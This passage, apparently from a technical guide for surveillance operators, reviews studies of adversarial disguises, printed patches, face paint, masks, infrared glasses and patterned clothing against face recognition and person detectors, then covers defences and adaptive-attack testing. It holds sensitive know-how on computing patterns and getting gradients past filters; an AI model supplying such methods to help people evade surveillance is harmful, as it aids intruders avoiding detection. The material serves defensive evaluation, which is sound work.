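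Much of the improvement disappeared with a longer list. When QMagFace had only the 39 participants to choose from, the snood with lines worked for 38% of white participants. With 3,000 strangers added, the snood worked for 80%, while the failure rate for undisguised white participants rose only from 0% to 5%. A disguised face may still be closer to its owner's picture than to the other 38, but adding thousands of pictures makes it more likely that one of them is closer. A supplier's test with a short list can therefore make a system look much more resistant to disguises than it is.

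Nearly all of these failures happened at the matching step. In the test with the longer list, the software found 345 faces in white participants' videos with the lined snood, compared with 373 in their videos without a disguise. The older software sometimes failed earlier, when it was looking for a face. In 2023, the best combination against the snood with blobs found only six faces in all the white participants' videos. The software couldn't have correctly named a third of the 22 people from six faces, so the published accuracy apparently leaves out videos in which it found no face, and the snood's real success rate was higher than 67%.

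The effect of the light-emitting hat can depend on the wearer's skin colour. Its white light washed out the nose and outline of white faces. In 2023, the best combination identified 75% of black participants with the light on and 88% with no disguise, a difference of one person in a group of eight. Petrelli and colleagues write that the light made black participants easier to recognise, but these results don't show that.

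Disguises also caused wrong matches. The software mistook white participants for one bearded man from India 55 times when they were undisguised and about 950 times when they were disguised. There were ten disguised conditions and only one undisguised, so the average per condition rose from 55 to about 95. If a man with such a face were on a watchlist, officers would keep receiving alerts naming him when he was somewhere else.

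### Computed glasses, patches and face paint

The best-known early computed disguise is a pair of glasses from 2016. Sharif and colleagues put a brightly coloured pattern on the frames to make face recognition software mistake the wearer for another person. According to Petrelli and colleagues, the test kept the wearer and camera in fixed positions under perfect lighting, so it is weak evidence of how the glasses would work on someone walking through a station.

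In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked face detection without access to the target systems. They stuck a 5 × 6 cm printed patch on each cheek, leaving the eyes, nose and mouth uncovered. To compute the pattern, they photographed the wearer eight times and ran the pictures through three public face detectors. They made a heat map of the areas that contributed most to each detector's score, then averaged the three maps. They adjusted the pattern until the averaged map was as even as possible, so that the face no longer stood out. Using several detectors helps the pattern work on other detectors, because its effect can't depend on a weakness in only one.

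At 60 cm, the patches had a 97.5% attack success rate against detectors that the researchers had not used to compute them. Ten kinds of random patch had no such effect, so merely covering the cheeks did not hide the face. The patches also worked in demonstrations on four phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera, though Ma and colleagues show examples rather than success rates. The 17 participants included people with glasses and hats.

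The main limit of the patches is distance. In videos of a patched face, the software found the face in 0.5% of frames at 30 cm, 1.7% at 60 cm and 5.4% at 90 cm, the longest distance tested. People stand about this close to a payment terminal or a door lock. A camera several metres away would capture the pattern in far less detail, and smaller patches quickly lost their effect even at close range. A person nearby would also notice two printed squares, although the researchers produced a version that looks like part of a medical mask.

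In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used face paint to attack the matching step. They limited the design to stripes or chevrons that an amateur can paint in five to ten minutes. Their program searched for one design that would work on any face, adjusting the width, angle and colours to reduce the similarity between pictures of the same person. They computed designs on four recognition models and tested them on ten.

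In simulations, an image generator "painted" the best design onto photographs, and the models' average accuracy at recognising pairs of pictures as the same person fell to 26%. The researchers then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in good, even light. The result was much weaker:

| Paint on real faces | Average accuracy | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
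| Random chevrons | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Computed stripes, limited colours | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |
| Computed chevrons, any colours | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

Computed chevrons lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points more on average than random paint did. Results varied widely between models. The weakest would miss about half of the painted pairs, and the strongest would miss 3%. The paint moved most similarity scores towards the threshold, but not always below it. That may explain why several participants could not unlock their phones, which probably use a stricter threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the paint might also work better against very large databases, but they did not test this.

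### Ordinary face masks

Most people who cover their faces do so without computing anything. During the pandemic, NIST tested how well algorithms recognise people in medical masks. Its first report, in July 2020, covered 89 algorithms from before the pandemic, and even the best of them failed to match about 5% of masked faces. In two examples from that period in NIST (2020), masks raised one algorithm's failure rate from 0.4% to 2.4% and another's from 1% to 43%.

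The second report, by Ngan and colleagues, followed in November and used 6.2 million photographs. The algorithms compared visa application photographs with pictures taken at US borders, to which the researchers had added digital masks. The thresholds allowed no more than one false match in 100,000 comparisons of different people. Without masks, the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3% of true matches. With the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face, they missed about 5%. Some other algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of unmasked faces missed 10% to 40% of masked ones.

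For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the miss rate by about 6, a normally worn mask by 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones, for unknown reasons.

Adding masked pictures to the watchlist reduced misses for many algorithms, but when both pictures being compared showed a mask, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. Two developers had avoided this problem, so operators may want to ask suppliers about it.

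The 2020 results probably overstate how often current software fails to recognize masked faces. The median miss rate on masked faces fell by about a quarter in the first months of the pandemic, and some developers reduced theirs tenfold. NIST was still running its test in December 2023, according to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, which sells recognition software. The newer models in the studies of snoods and face paint also performed better on partly hidden faces.

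For surveillance, however, the NIST figures are too optimistic in other ways. The people in the photographs were mostly looking at the camera with their eyes uncovered, and each algorithm compared each photograph with one other picture rather than a whole watchlist. An evader can look down and wear sunglasses as well as a mask. Ngan and colleagues advise operators to test their own algorithm on their own images of people wearing real masks.

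### What knowledge of the model adds

Knowing the model mainly lets an evader cover less of their face. The cheek patches left the eyes, nose and mouth in view, and random patches of the same kind did not work at all. The designers' masks failed when they left the eyes uncovered, although Petrelli and colleagues cite other researchers who succeeded with a computed pattern on a mask over the nose and mouth. An evader who knows the model can also aim to be misidentified as a particular person, which isn't possible with an ordinary scarf.

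A disguise does not have to be computed to have a strong effect. Dusty goggles worked for 76% to 89% of participants against a 2024 model with a long list, while the best computed face paint lowered average accuracy by only 19 percentage points. The two tests are not directly comparable because the first used video of people walking and the second used carefully lit photographs. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues themselves write that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

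Covering the face can attract a guard, and some places restrict it by law. A computed pattern might avoid these problems. Goggles are less of a problem on someone dressed as a maintenance worker, as Petrelli and colleagues imagined an evader would be. An operator should therefore test cheap coverings that look normal at the site before paying a laboratory to compute patterns.

Neither approach protects someone the operator is determined to find. In a survey of tools against face recognition, also titled *SoK*, Wenger, Shan and colleagues assume that the operator scans large numbers of people. They warn that current tools would probably fail against a targeted effort, such as hiring a private investigator.

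### Infrared eyewear

Some eyewear uses near-infrared light to blind the camera rather than cause errors in the recognition model. People can't see this light, but most camera sensors can detect it. Colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks this light by day, because it would distort the colours. Many surveillance cameras move the filter aside at night and light the scene with their own infrared lamps.

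Infrared-emitting glasses have small lamps in the frame. If their light reaches the camera's sensor, it causes glare over the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Infrared-reflecting glasses need no battery. They have a similar effect by reflecting the camera's own infrared light back towards it, so they only work on cameras with infrared lamps.

| Camera | Emitting glasses | Reflecting glasses |
|---|---|---|
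| Colour camera with its filter in place | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Night camera with infrared lamps | Glare | Glare |
| Night camera without lamps | Glare | Little effect |
| Thermal camera | Little effect | Little effect |

Thermal cameras detect much longer wavelengths than near-infrared lamps emit, so glare from the lamps does not affect them. But ordinary eyeglass lenses hide the eyes from thermal cameras, because glass and most plastics block heat radiation.

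Public test results are scarce. Discover Magazine's *21st century camouflage confuses face detectors* mentions glasses with near-infrared lamps as a design idea. Petrelli and colleagues built a pair for their lab tests, but it failed in daylight with one of their cameras, which may have had a good infrared filter. A pair with ultraviolet lamps worked in different lighting conditions, perhaps because such lamps often give off some visible violet light. Both pairs were too bulky for the participants to wear, so there are no success rates for people walking past a camera.

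Passersby can't see the glare, but a guard watching a monitor sees a bright patch instead of a face. An operator can test whether a camera is vulnerable by pointing a television remote control at it, once by day and once at night. If the remote's infrared lamp shows up as a bright spot, infrared glasses could work against that camera.

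## Measuring how easily a system is evaded

Pointing a television remote at a camera takes a minute and gives a clear result. Measuring how often a disguise or printed pattern works takes longer, because the success rate depends on the threshold, the camera, the distance, the light and the wearer. A proper test deals with these in the order below. An operator reading someone else's figure can use the same steps to check what the testers skipped.

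### Settings, baseline and controls

Testers first record the software version, the threshold and the alert rule, and keep them unchanged until the test ends. The clothing tests described earlier used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and a pattern that works at 0.7 may fail at the warehouse's 0.5. Testers who save the score of every box can also plot recall against the threshold, as Hu and colleagues did for AdvTexture. Their clothes hid a wearer seen from directly in front or behind at practically every threshold above 0.1, so a somewhat lower threshold would not have helped the operator.

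Next, staff walk past the camera in ordinary clothes, which gives the rate at which the system misses people anyway. They repeat the walks in the suspect pattern and in two controls, a random pattern and a plain black garment, which both cover the same area of the body. Suppose the warehouse operator takes 200 pictures of each, with the same people in the same places:

| Clothes | Pictures in which the detector misses the person | Miss rate |
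|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5% |
| Plain black | 36 | 18% |
| Random pattern | 44 | 22% |
| Computed pattern | 92 | 46% |

A tester who left out the ordinary clothes would credit the pattern with all 46%. A tester who compared the pattern only with ordinary clothes would credit it with 41 percentage points, although black cloth of the same size adds 13 without any pattern. The computed print adds 24 points over the random pattern. The operator needs the totals as well as the differences, and the 18% for black clothes may be the most worrying of these figures, because any thief can get black clothes.

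*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* used controls of this kind. Five volunteers stood in groups of two to four, wearing the computed clothes, random-pattern clothes or ordinary clothes, or holding a patch from a rival method. The researchers lacked special materials such as low-emissivity film, so they left out two other rival methods.

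### New people, new places and realistic distances

A program can fit a pattern so closely to the photographs it works from that the pattern fails to hide anyone else. Testers therefore need people and scenes that weren't used to compute it. Xu and colleagues filmed 24 test videos of their T-shirt later, and made others with new people in new places. In another test, the wearers exaggerated their walk to distort the print. But the researchers filmed everything with one model of phone, so they could not tell whether the shirt would work on other cameras.

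An organised gang might compute a pattern for its own members in front of the warehouse's fence. Testing patterns only on new people and places would understate that danger, so an operator who expects such a gang should also test them on the people and places they were computed for, and report the two results separately.

In April 2026, Yan and colleagues tested printed patches 24 cm square at different distances and angles. The wearer stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to one side or the other. They ran 20 trials in each of these nine positions and found the patch more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. A camera on a fence or a station ceiling is usually much farther away than 1.5 metres, which they treat as long range for surveillance.

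If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and the software shrinks its picture to 640 pixels across, the view at 1.5 metres is 3 metres wide and the patch is 51 pixels wide. At 15 metres, the view is 30 metres wide and the patch is only 5 pixels wide, too few to show much of a pattern. At half a metre, by contrast, a widescreen picture shows a strip of the body only 56 cm high. The patch takes up over 40% of that height, so a plain grey square of the same size might also confuse the detector.

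The three angles also span only 60 of the 360 degrees from which a camera may film someone. Wang and colleagues tested both their AdvTiles clothes and AdvCaT, the older computed camouflage, over the full circle. AdvCaT's success rate varied widely between angles, which an average would hide. The success rate also varies with distance. Hu and colleagues report 85.9% for AdvCaT clothes in their main physical test, but a minimum of 61.5% across all distances under 4 metres.

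Testers should repeat the walks by day, at dusk and at night. A night camera with infrared lamps may record a colourful print as nearly plain cloth, because many dyes reflect infrared light about equally well.

### The same patch on six cameras

In 2024, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones. One person carried a patch, and another stood nearby without one as a control. In the scene that opens the paper, the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues hides the person carrying it on only one of the six devices, while a new patch hides them on all six. They also took 20 photographs of each patch with each device and ran them through the detector YOLOv5. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

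| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 patch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New patch, computed without a camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New patch, computed with a camera model | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

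The camera model is a neural network that imitates the processing inside a camera, with six adjustable settings that control colour, tone and noise reduction. The program alternates between improving the patch for 20 steps and changing the camera settings for 20 steps to make the patch fail. The final patch therefore has to work even with the settings that suit it least. Choosing the settings at random did not help, as those patches averaged 68% on the real cameras, compared with 70% without a camera model and 96% with the alternating method.

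The patch computed without a camera model already succeeded far more often than the 2019 patch, so most of the new patch's advantage does not come from the camera model. The differences between devices in the 2019 patch's row may also be partly due to chance. If its true success rate were the same on all six devices, 20 photographs from each would still produce a spread this wide roughly one time in ten.

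A digital test in the same paper gives better evidence that the camera matters. It used 855 people in 288 photographs and changed only the simulated camera settings. The 2019 patch had a success rate of 20% on the original photographs and between 23% and 38% with four other settings, although Wei and colleagues describe a camera's processing as a natural defence. The four settings also made random noise more effective, raising its success rate from 7% to as much as 15%, so a control measured with one camera can't be used for another.

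The digital test also shows that relying on average precision (AP) can lead an operator to prepare for the wrong patch. On the original photographs, the new patch had a higher ASR than T-SEA, at 54% compared with 45%, even though T-SEA lowered AP further, to 21 compared with 38. T-SEA made the detector draw many extra boxes, which count as false alarms and reduce AP without hiding anyone. On the real cameras, where even a box around half the body counted as a detection, T-SEA hid its carrier in one photograph out of 120.

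The warehouse's twelve colour cameras are the same model, so testing one may be enough if they all have the same settings. The operator should repeat the test after a firmware update, because an update can change the processing.

### The worst case

Suppose the 200 warehouse pictures of the computed pattern come from four places, with 50 pictures from each. The detector misses the wearer in 42 pictures at the gate, 30 at the east fence, 15 at the west fence and 5 in the yard. The average miss rate is 46%, but an evader who knows the site will enter by the gate, where the miss rate is 84%. If a report gives only the average, readers can't see that the gate is the weak spot or that the cheapest remedy may be to move one camera.

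The highest of several measured rates is usually partly due to chance. A rate of 84% measured on 50 pictures is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 94%, and the range is probably wider because many of the pictures are alike. Testers should therefore return to the place with the highest rate, record new people there, and report the second result.

### Letting people try

A program that improves printed patterns can't find other kinds of evasion, such as hiding under a cardboard box. People think of these quickly, as the Marines and the designers in the face recognition study did. The last step is therefore to invite people who did not build the system, tell them in outline how it works, and give each team a small budget and a fixed number of attempts to evade it. Warehouse staff, students and security guards from another site would all be suitable.

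The testers should log every attempt, including failures. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, a team that makes five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once, but the passing thief in the threat model has only one attempt. If the testers report only that they got in, the operator can't tell whether it took them one attempt or fifty.

If the system has a special defence against patterns, the testers also need adaptive attacks, which the next section covers. The measures so far count single pictures, but a person crossing the yard appears in hundreds of frames, so rates for whole crossings must be measured separately.

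### noRecognition's digital tests

Bill Swearingen, a security professional, spent about a year developing patterns to evade surveillance software for his noRecognition project. Whenever a model still recognised what the pattern covered, his program changed the pattern and tried again. The project reports 31.7 million trials on eleven models, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. Most of these were probably steps in the search for better patterns, so the number measures effort and computing power rather than how often the patterns worked.

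hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), which describes the project under its other name, lists the eleven models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors comes from the firmware of a commercial camera in actual use. The project's test procedure has several of the features recommended above. It compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same area and subtracts the black garment's miss rate. It uses people who played no part in computing the pattern, and it reports the worst angle. That is the worst angle for the wearer, though, and an operator needs to know the angle at which the pattern works best.

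The best result against the detector from the real camera was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 61.7%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.617 and n = 240, the square root is 0.031, so the interval is 61.7% plus or minus 6.2 points, or about 56% to 68%. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

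The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but pictures of the same person in the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. A video camera records 240 frames in about ten seconds, and they may contain little more information than one. A common correction replaces n with a smaller effective number:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of pictures of each person. The correlation ρ is 0 if results for the same person are no more alike than results for different people, and 1 if they are always identical. The two accounts don't give the number of people, but suppose there were 20, with 12 pictures each and ρ = 0.3. The 240 pictures are equivalent to about 56 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 49% and 74%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 20, and the interval would be 40% to 83%. With ρ = 0.3, taking 120 pictures of each person instead of 12 would raise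 the effective number of pictures only from 56 to 65, so testers who want a narrower interval should recruit more people.

The interval also doesn't account for choosing the best of many patterns. Suppose a thousand patterns all have a true miss rate of 55%, and a tester tries each on 240 independent pictures. By luck alone, the best will score about 65%. Using new people doesn't prevent this if the tester picks the pattern that did best on them. The chosen pattern needs another test on pictures that weren't used to choose it.

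Neither account gives the black garment's miss rate for those 240 trials. If it was 10%, the pattern added about 52 percentage points, but if it was 40%, the pattern added only 22. The project also simulated the printing and the camera, and had full access to the models' weights, as Assodigitale notes. T-SEA's fall from 45% on image files to almost nothing on real cameras is a reason to wait for results on cloth. Still, anyone who operates a camera whose weights were used in the project should test the result without waiting.

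### The Toyota and the Flock camera

On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns. The car had driven past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read licence plates and record a vehicle's make, model and colour. The camera reportedly filmed the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

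Some reports were cautious from the start. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the car channel that had worked with the hacker, had not yet released its video. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* added that nobody had published raw logs or an independent audit.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes the video, which appeared around the start of September and showed a more complicated result. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, it saves a photograph only when its confidence is above 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score by only about 15 points. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect.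 The team then covered the windows as well, and the camera failed to trigger.

| Body of the car | Windows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped | Clear | Detected |
| Patterned wrap | Clear | Detected |
| Patterned wrap | Covered | Not triggered |
| Unwrapped | Covered | None reported |
| Plain wrap | Covered | None reported |

The last two rows are the missing controls. Windows help make a car recognizable as a car, so covering them may have been enough on its own. Without those rows, nobody can tell whether the pattern contributed anything. The article also doesn't report how often the car passed the camera in each state. If it passed only once with its windows covered, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 3% to 100%.

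The measured evasion rate also depends on the score threshold. noRecognition's digital tests count a miss only when the score falls below 0.25. A car whose score had dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 would therefore count as detected, but a camera with a threshold of 0.75 would not save a photograph of it.

If the August claim referred to the run with covered windows, it was true but omitted the most important detail. Virgilio's *Elude le telecamere di sorveglianza con un trucco assurdo* also credits the graphics on the bodywork and does not mention the windows. An operator with a similar camera and a roll of plain vinyl can fill in the missing rows in an afternoon on private ground, making at least 20 passes in each condition. A panel van would be a sensible addition because it has few windows.

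### Adversarial clothing on sale

noRecognition also sells clothes. Its crowdfunding campaign aimed for $5,000 and raised more than $40,000, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). The range includes a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter, in runs of 50, and each item has its own pattern. The 61.7% therefore can't be taken as the success rate of any particular garment. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off his website so that camera operators cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

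Early reports were also unclear about how many models a single pattern can beat. TechSpot wrote that the project had produced patterns that can defeat all eleven models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested, but was still looking for one pattern that works across many of them. Someone who wears the same shirt past several kinds of camera needs that single pattern, which is much harder to find.

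The Italian label Cap_able sells knitwear that it says makes versions of the detector YOLO mistake the wearer for an animal. News outlets reported this as protection from facial recognition, which is a different kind of software. NtechLab, which sells facial recognition, then ran its own program on Cap_able's demonstration video and said it had found every face, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab has an interest in that result, but its claim and Cap_able's can both be true because the knitwear leaves the face uncovered.

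The most useful public test of such products is Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. The reviewer set an Imou consumer camera to send an alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it in her normal clothes and in each product. All four Yelo Pomelo products and all the AntiAI Clothing garments prevented an alert, but a second program, which detects human poses, still detected her in them. Glasses designed to block or reflect infrared light did not prevent an alert, but did stop her phone from recognising her face.

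The garments did beat a real camera, and the walk in normal clothes provides a baseline. But the review mentions no plain garment of the same cut. When every garment from two sellers beats the same camera, the camera may be easy to beat, and a plain hooded top might have worked as well. In tests based on phone alerts, the tester should walk past in normal clothes after each garment as well as before it, because some cameras limit how often they notify their owner.

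In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing before a camera that drew a box labelled "person" around him and holding up a green and pink shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. The box disappeared, came back when he took the shirt away, and disappeared again when he put it back. This repetition makes a passing software fault an unlikely explanation. But holding up a shirt also covers the body, so a test with a plain shirt held the same way is needed to tell whether the pattern or the covering made the box disappear.

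In July 2026, Digital Trends cited the researcher Jennifer Bell as saying that these products had not undergone independent real-world testing. Operators can do some of that testing themselves by buying a few of the cheaper garments, along with plain ones of the same cut, and running them all through the procedure above on the site's own cameras. T-shirts covered with fake faces start at €35, while a Cap_able hoodie costs €620.

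## Hardening the detector and testing the defence

When a test shows that a pattern hides people from the cameras, the operator can change the software as well as the site. A filter can erase suspicious areas of the image before the detector runs, a limiter can weaken unusually strong signals inside the network, and the developer can retrain the detector on attacked pictures. Each of these defences stops some patterns, but many researchers have not tested whether they still work once the evader knows about them.

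### Erasing suspicious areas

Computed patterns tend to be busier than walls, roads and plain clothes. A filter called local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and flattens the areas where it changes most. Other filters slide a small window over the picture and calculate the entropy of its pixels:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels in the window that have brightness k. A window of uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and a window with 16 equally common greys has an entropy of 4. The filter Jedi marks windows with high entropy, uses a second network to complete the outline of the suspected patch, and fills in that area using the surrounding pixels.

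Developers can also train a network to find patches. SAC marks individual pixels and then completes the patch's shape, while NAPGuard draws a box around each patch. NutNet instead uses a network trained to rebuild only clean pictures, and blanks out any part of an image that the network rebuilds badly.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared these filters in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They computed 94 patterns with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors and added each pattern to 1,000 photographs. The table gives the average precision (AP) for people, averaged over the detectors. The figures for clean photographs come from the paper's supplement.

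| Filter | What it looks for | AP, clean photographs | AP, patched photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.7 | 30.7 |
| SAC | Learned patch pixels | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| NAPGuard | Learned patch boxes | 92.7 | 75.9 |
| PAD | Areas unlike their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| NutNet | Areas it rebuilds badly | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| LGS | Sharp changes in brightness | 86.6 | 71.6 |

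The trained patch finders may make a detector miss people in boldly patterned clothes, even though they appear not to reduce accuracy on clean photographs. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports a digital test in which SAC cut AP from 88.5 to 48.5 for people in clothes with a random pattern. The same pattern had almost no effect on the undefended detector.

Some filters take too long to run. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, so twelve cameras that each send one frame a second would need 360 computers working at that speed. PAD also did worse than several other filters on 540 frames that Zheng and colleagues shot with a phone, because it mistook people for patches and erased them.

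### Limiting strong signals

A patch has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the body, so it usually produces unusually strong signals inside the network. Feature norm clipping (FNC) sets a ceiling on them. At each position in the picture, the network holds a list of numbers, f, that describes what is there. If the length of this list exceeds a limit c, FNC scales it down:

f′ = f × min(1, c / ‖f‖)

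The toy detector from the section on computed patterns added 1.2 for a head and 1.5 for legs, subtracted 1.5, and scored the wearer at 0.14 because a pattern on the chest contributed −3. If no part of the body may contribute more than 1.5 in either direction, the total rises from −1.8 to −0.3 and the score to 0.43. A system with a threshold of 0.25 would detect the wearer again. But if the pattern also covers the legs, the legs can contribute −1.5 instead of +1.5, and the score can drop to 0.04.

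FNC can fail against large patches computed to beat it. The nine-defence study tested it on Faster R-CNN with square patches whose edge was 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the person, or about 36 cm on an adult. Against these patches, the undefended detector had an AP of 37.3. With FNC, AP was at least 53, even against a patch computed to beat FNC. The study then enlarged the patches in steps. At 1.5 times the original edge length, about 54 cm, the detector with FNC did no better against a patch computed to beat it than the undefended detector did against an ordinary one. Against patches computed without knowledge of FNC, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60 at every size, so a test with only those patches would not have revealed this weakness.

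FNC needs little extra computing, since it only rescales numbers the network has already produced. Its effect on accuracy varies. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, measured an AP of 96.8 with FNC and 96.2 without it on ordinary photographs, but 81.9 with FNC and 86.4 without it on computer-generated scenes.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights to make its errors on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training first changes each picture to make the errors as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights:

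minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y the correct boxes, f_θ the detector with weights θ, and L its error. The change to the picture is δ, the largest change allowed is ε, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part is an attack, which the developer computes with the gradient as an evader would. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered pictures.

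Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.2 on an ordinary picture and 3.0 after the worst permitted change, while another has 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first set, whereas adversarial training favours the second because it minimises the error after the worst change. The second set has a slightly larger error on pictures that nobody has attacked.

Training a detector on altered pictures can reduce its accuracy on clean ones only slightly. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on pictures altered by OSFD, the strongest of the whole-image attacks they compared. Its mean average precision (mAP) on clean pictures was 73.5, compared with 75.8 after the same training on clean pictures. On pictures altered by OSFD, its mAP was 69.1, compared with 8.3 after the clean training. When they used a different attack for training, reducing the share of altered pictures from 100%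 to 25% gained only about 2 points on clean pictures but lost 30 on those altered by OSFD.

If the inner attack needs ten gradient steps, each training step takes roughly eleven times as long. Li and colleagues use a shortcut that computes the gradients for the picture and the weights in the same pass, which brings the training time close to that of ordinary training. The finished detector runs as fast as one trained without the attack.

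The formula is designed to protect only against changes within the limit ε. The most common version allows every pixel to change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. A printed shirt changes pixels by far more than that, but this version still helps against shirts.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested nine such defences against adversarial clothes: LGS, Jedi, SAC, NAPGuard, FNC, the faint-change version of adversarial training, a second entropy filter (IDBD), a second method that clips features (APE), and UDF, which puts a computed frame around each picture.

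The researchers computed patterns for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person, placed in front of 376 background photographs. While computing each pattern, they shifted it at random by up to a tenth of its size so that it would still work if the tailor cut the cloth slightly off or the wearer had a different build. Separate sets of clothes targeted the undefended Faster R-CNN, the adversarially trained version and the version with FNC, and a fourth set targeted all three.

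Two people then wore each set of clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each combination of clothes and defence.

| Defence on the detector | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Made for adversarial training | Made for FNC | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% |
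| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 13.3% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training worked well against clothes made for the undefended detector, which succeeded in only 5.47% of frames (first column), but clothes made for the defence succeeded in 76.56%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the lower figure alone. The evader did not have to choose between the two sets of clothes, because the joint set succeeded in 64.84% of frames against adversarial training and in more against everything else.

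SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same rates as no defence in all four columns. The simplest explanation is that they found no patch and passed the frames on unchanged, because a pattern covering the whole garment leaves no separate patch to find. NAPGuard had been among the best filters in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, where the patterns were patches pasted onto photographs.

The clothes in the joint set were designed to beat only two of the nine defences, but they also beat the other seven. A pattern tailored to LGS or IDBD might work even better.

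All the rates are multiples of 1/128. 5.47% is 7 frames out of 128, 76.56% is 98 and 64.84% is 83. Presumably there were 64 frames of each of the two wearers, who were 22 and 28 years old and 178 and 188 cm tall. If frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the formula from the previous section reduces the 128 frames to about six independent ones, and the true rate for the joint set against adversarial training could lie anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The study can't rank the defences, because the five-point gap between adversarial training and IDBD in the last column is only six frames. The jump from 7 frames to 98 is much more reliable evidence, because the same two people wore both sets.

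The rate also varied with the viewing angle, which the averages don't show. It was worst when the wearer of the joint set faced the camera, at above 80% with every defence. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, so a camera that looks along the warehouse fence would be a better choice than one that looks straight at people climbing over it.

### Testing with adaptive attacks

Testing the defence with an existing pattern shows only whether that pattern still fools the detector. An organised gang that has bought the camera can compute a new pattern with the defence switched on, so the operator needs to test the defence with an adaptive attack, which is one designed to beat that specific defence.

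How testers build an adaptive attack depends on the defence. If every step is smooth arithmetic, as in FNC, they compute the gradient through the defence and the detector together. A filter that blanks out part of the picture gives no useful gradient, so they run the filter as usual but calculate the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. They can also limit the pattern to contrasts too weak to trigger the filter. If a separate network looks for patches, they add its score to the total they minimise when optimising the pattern.

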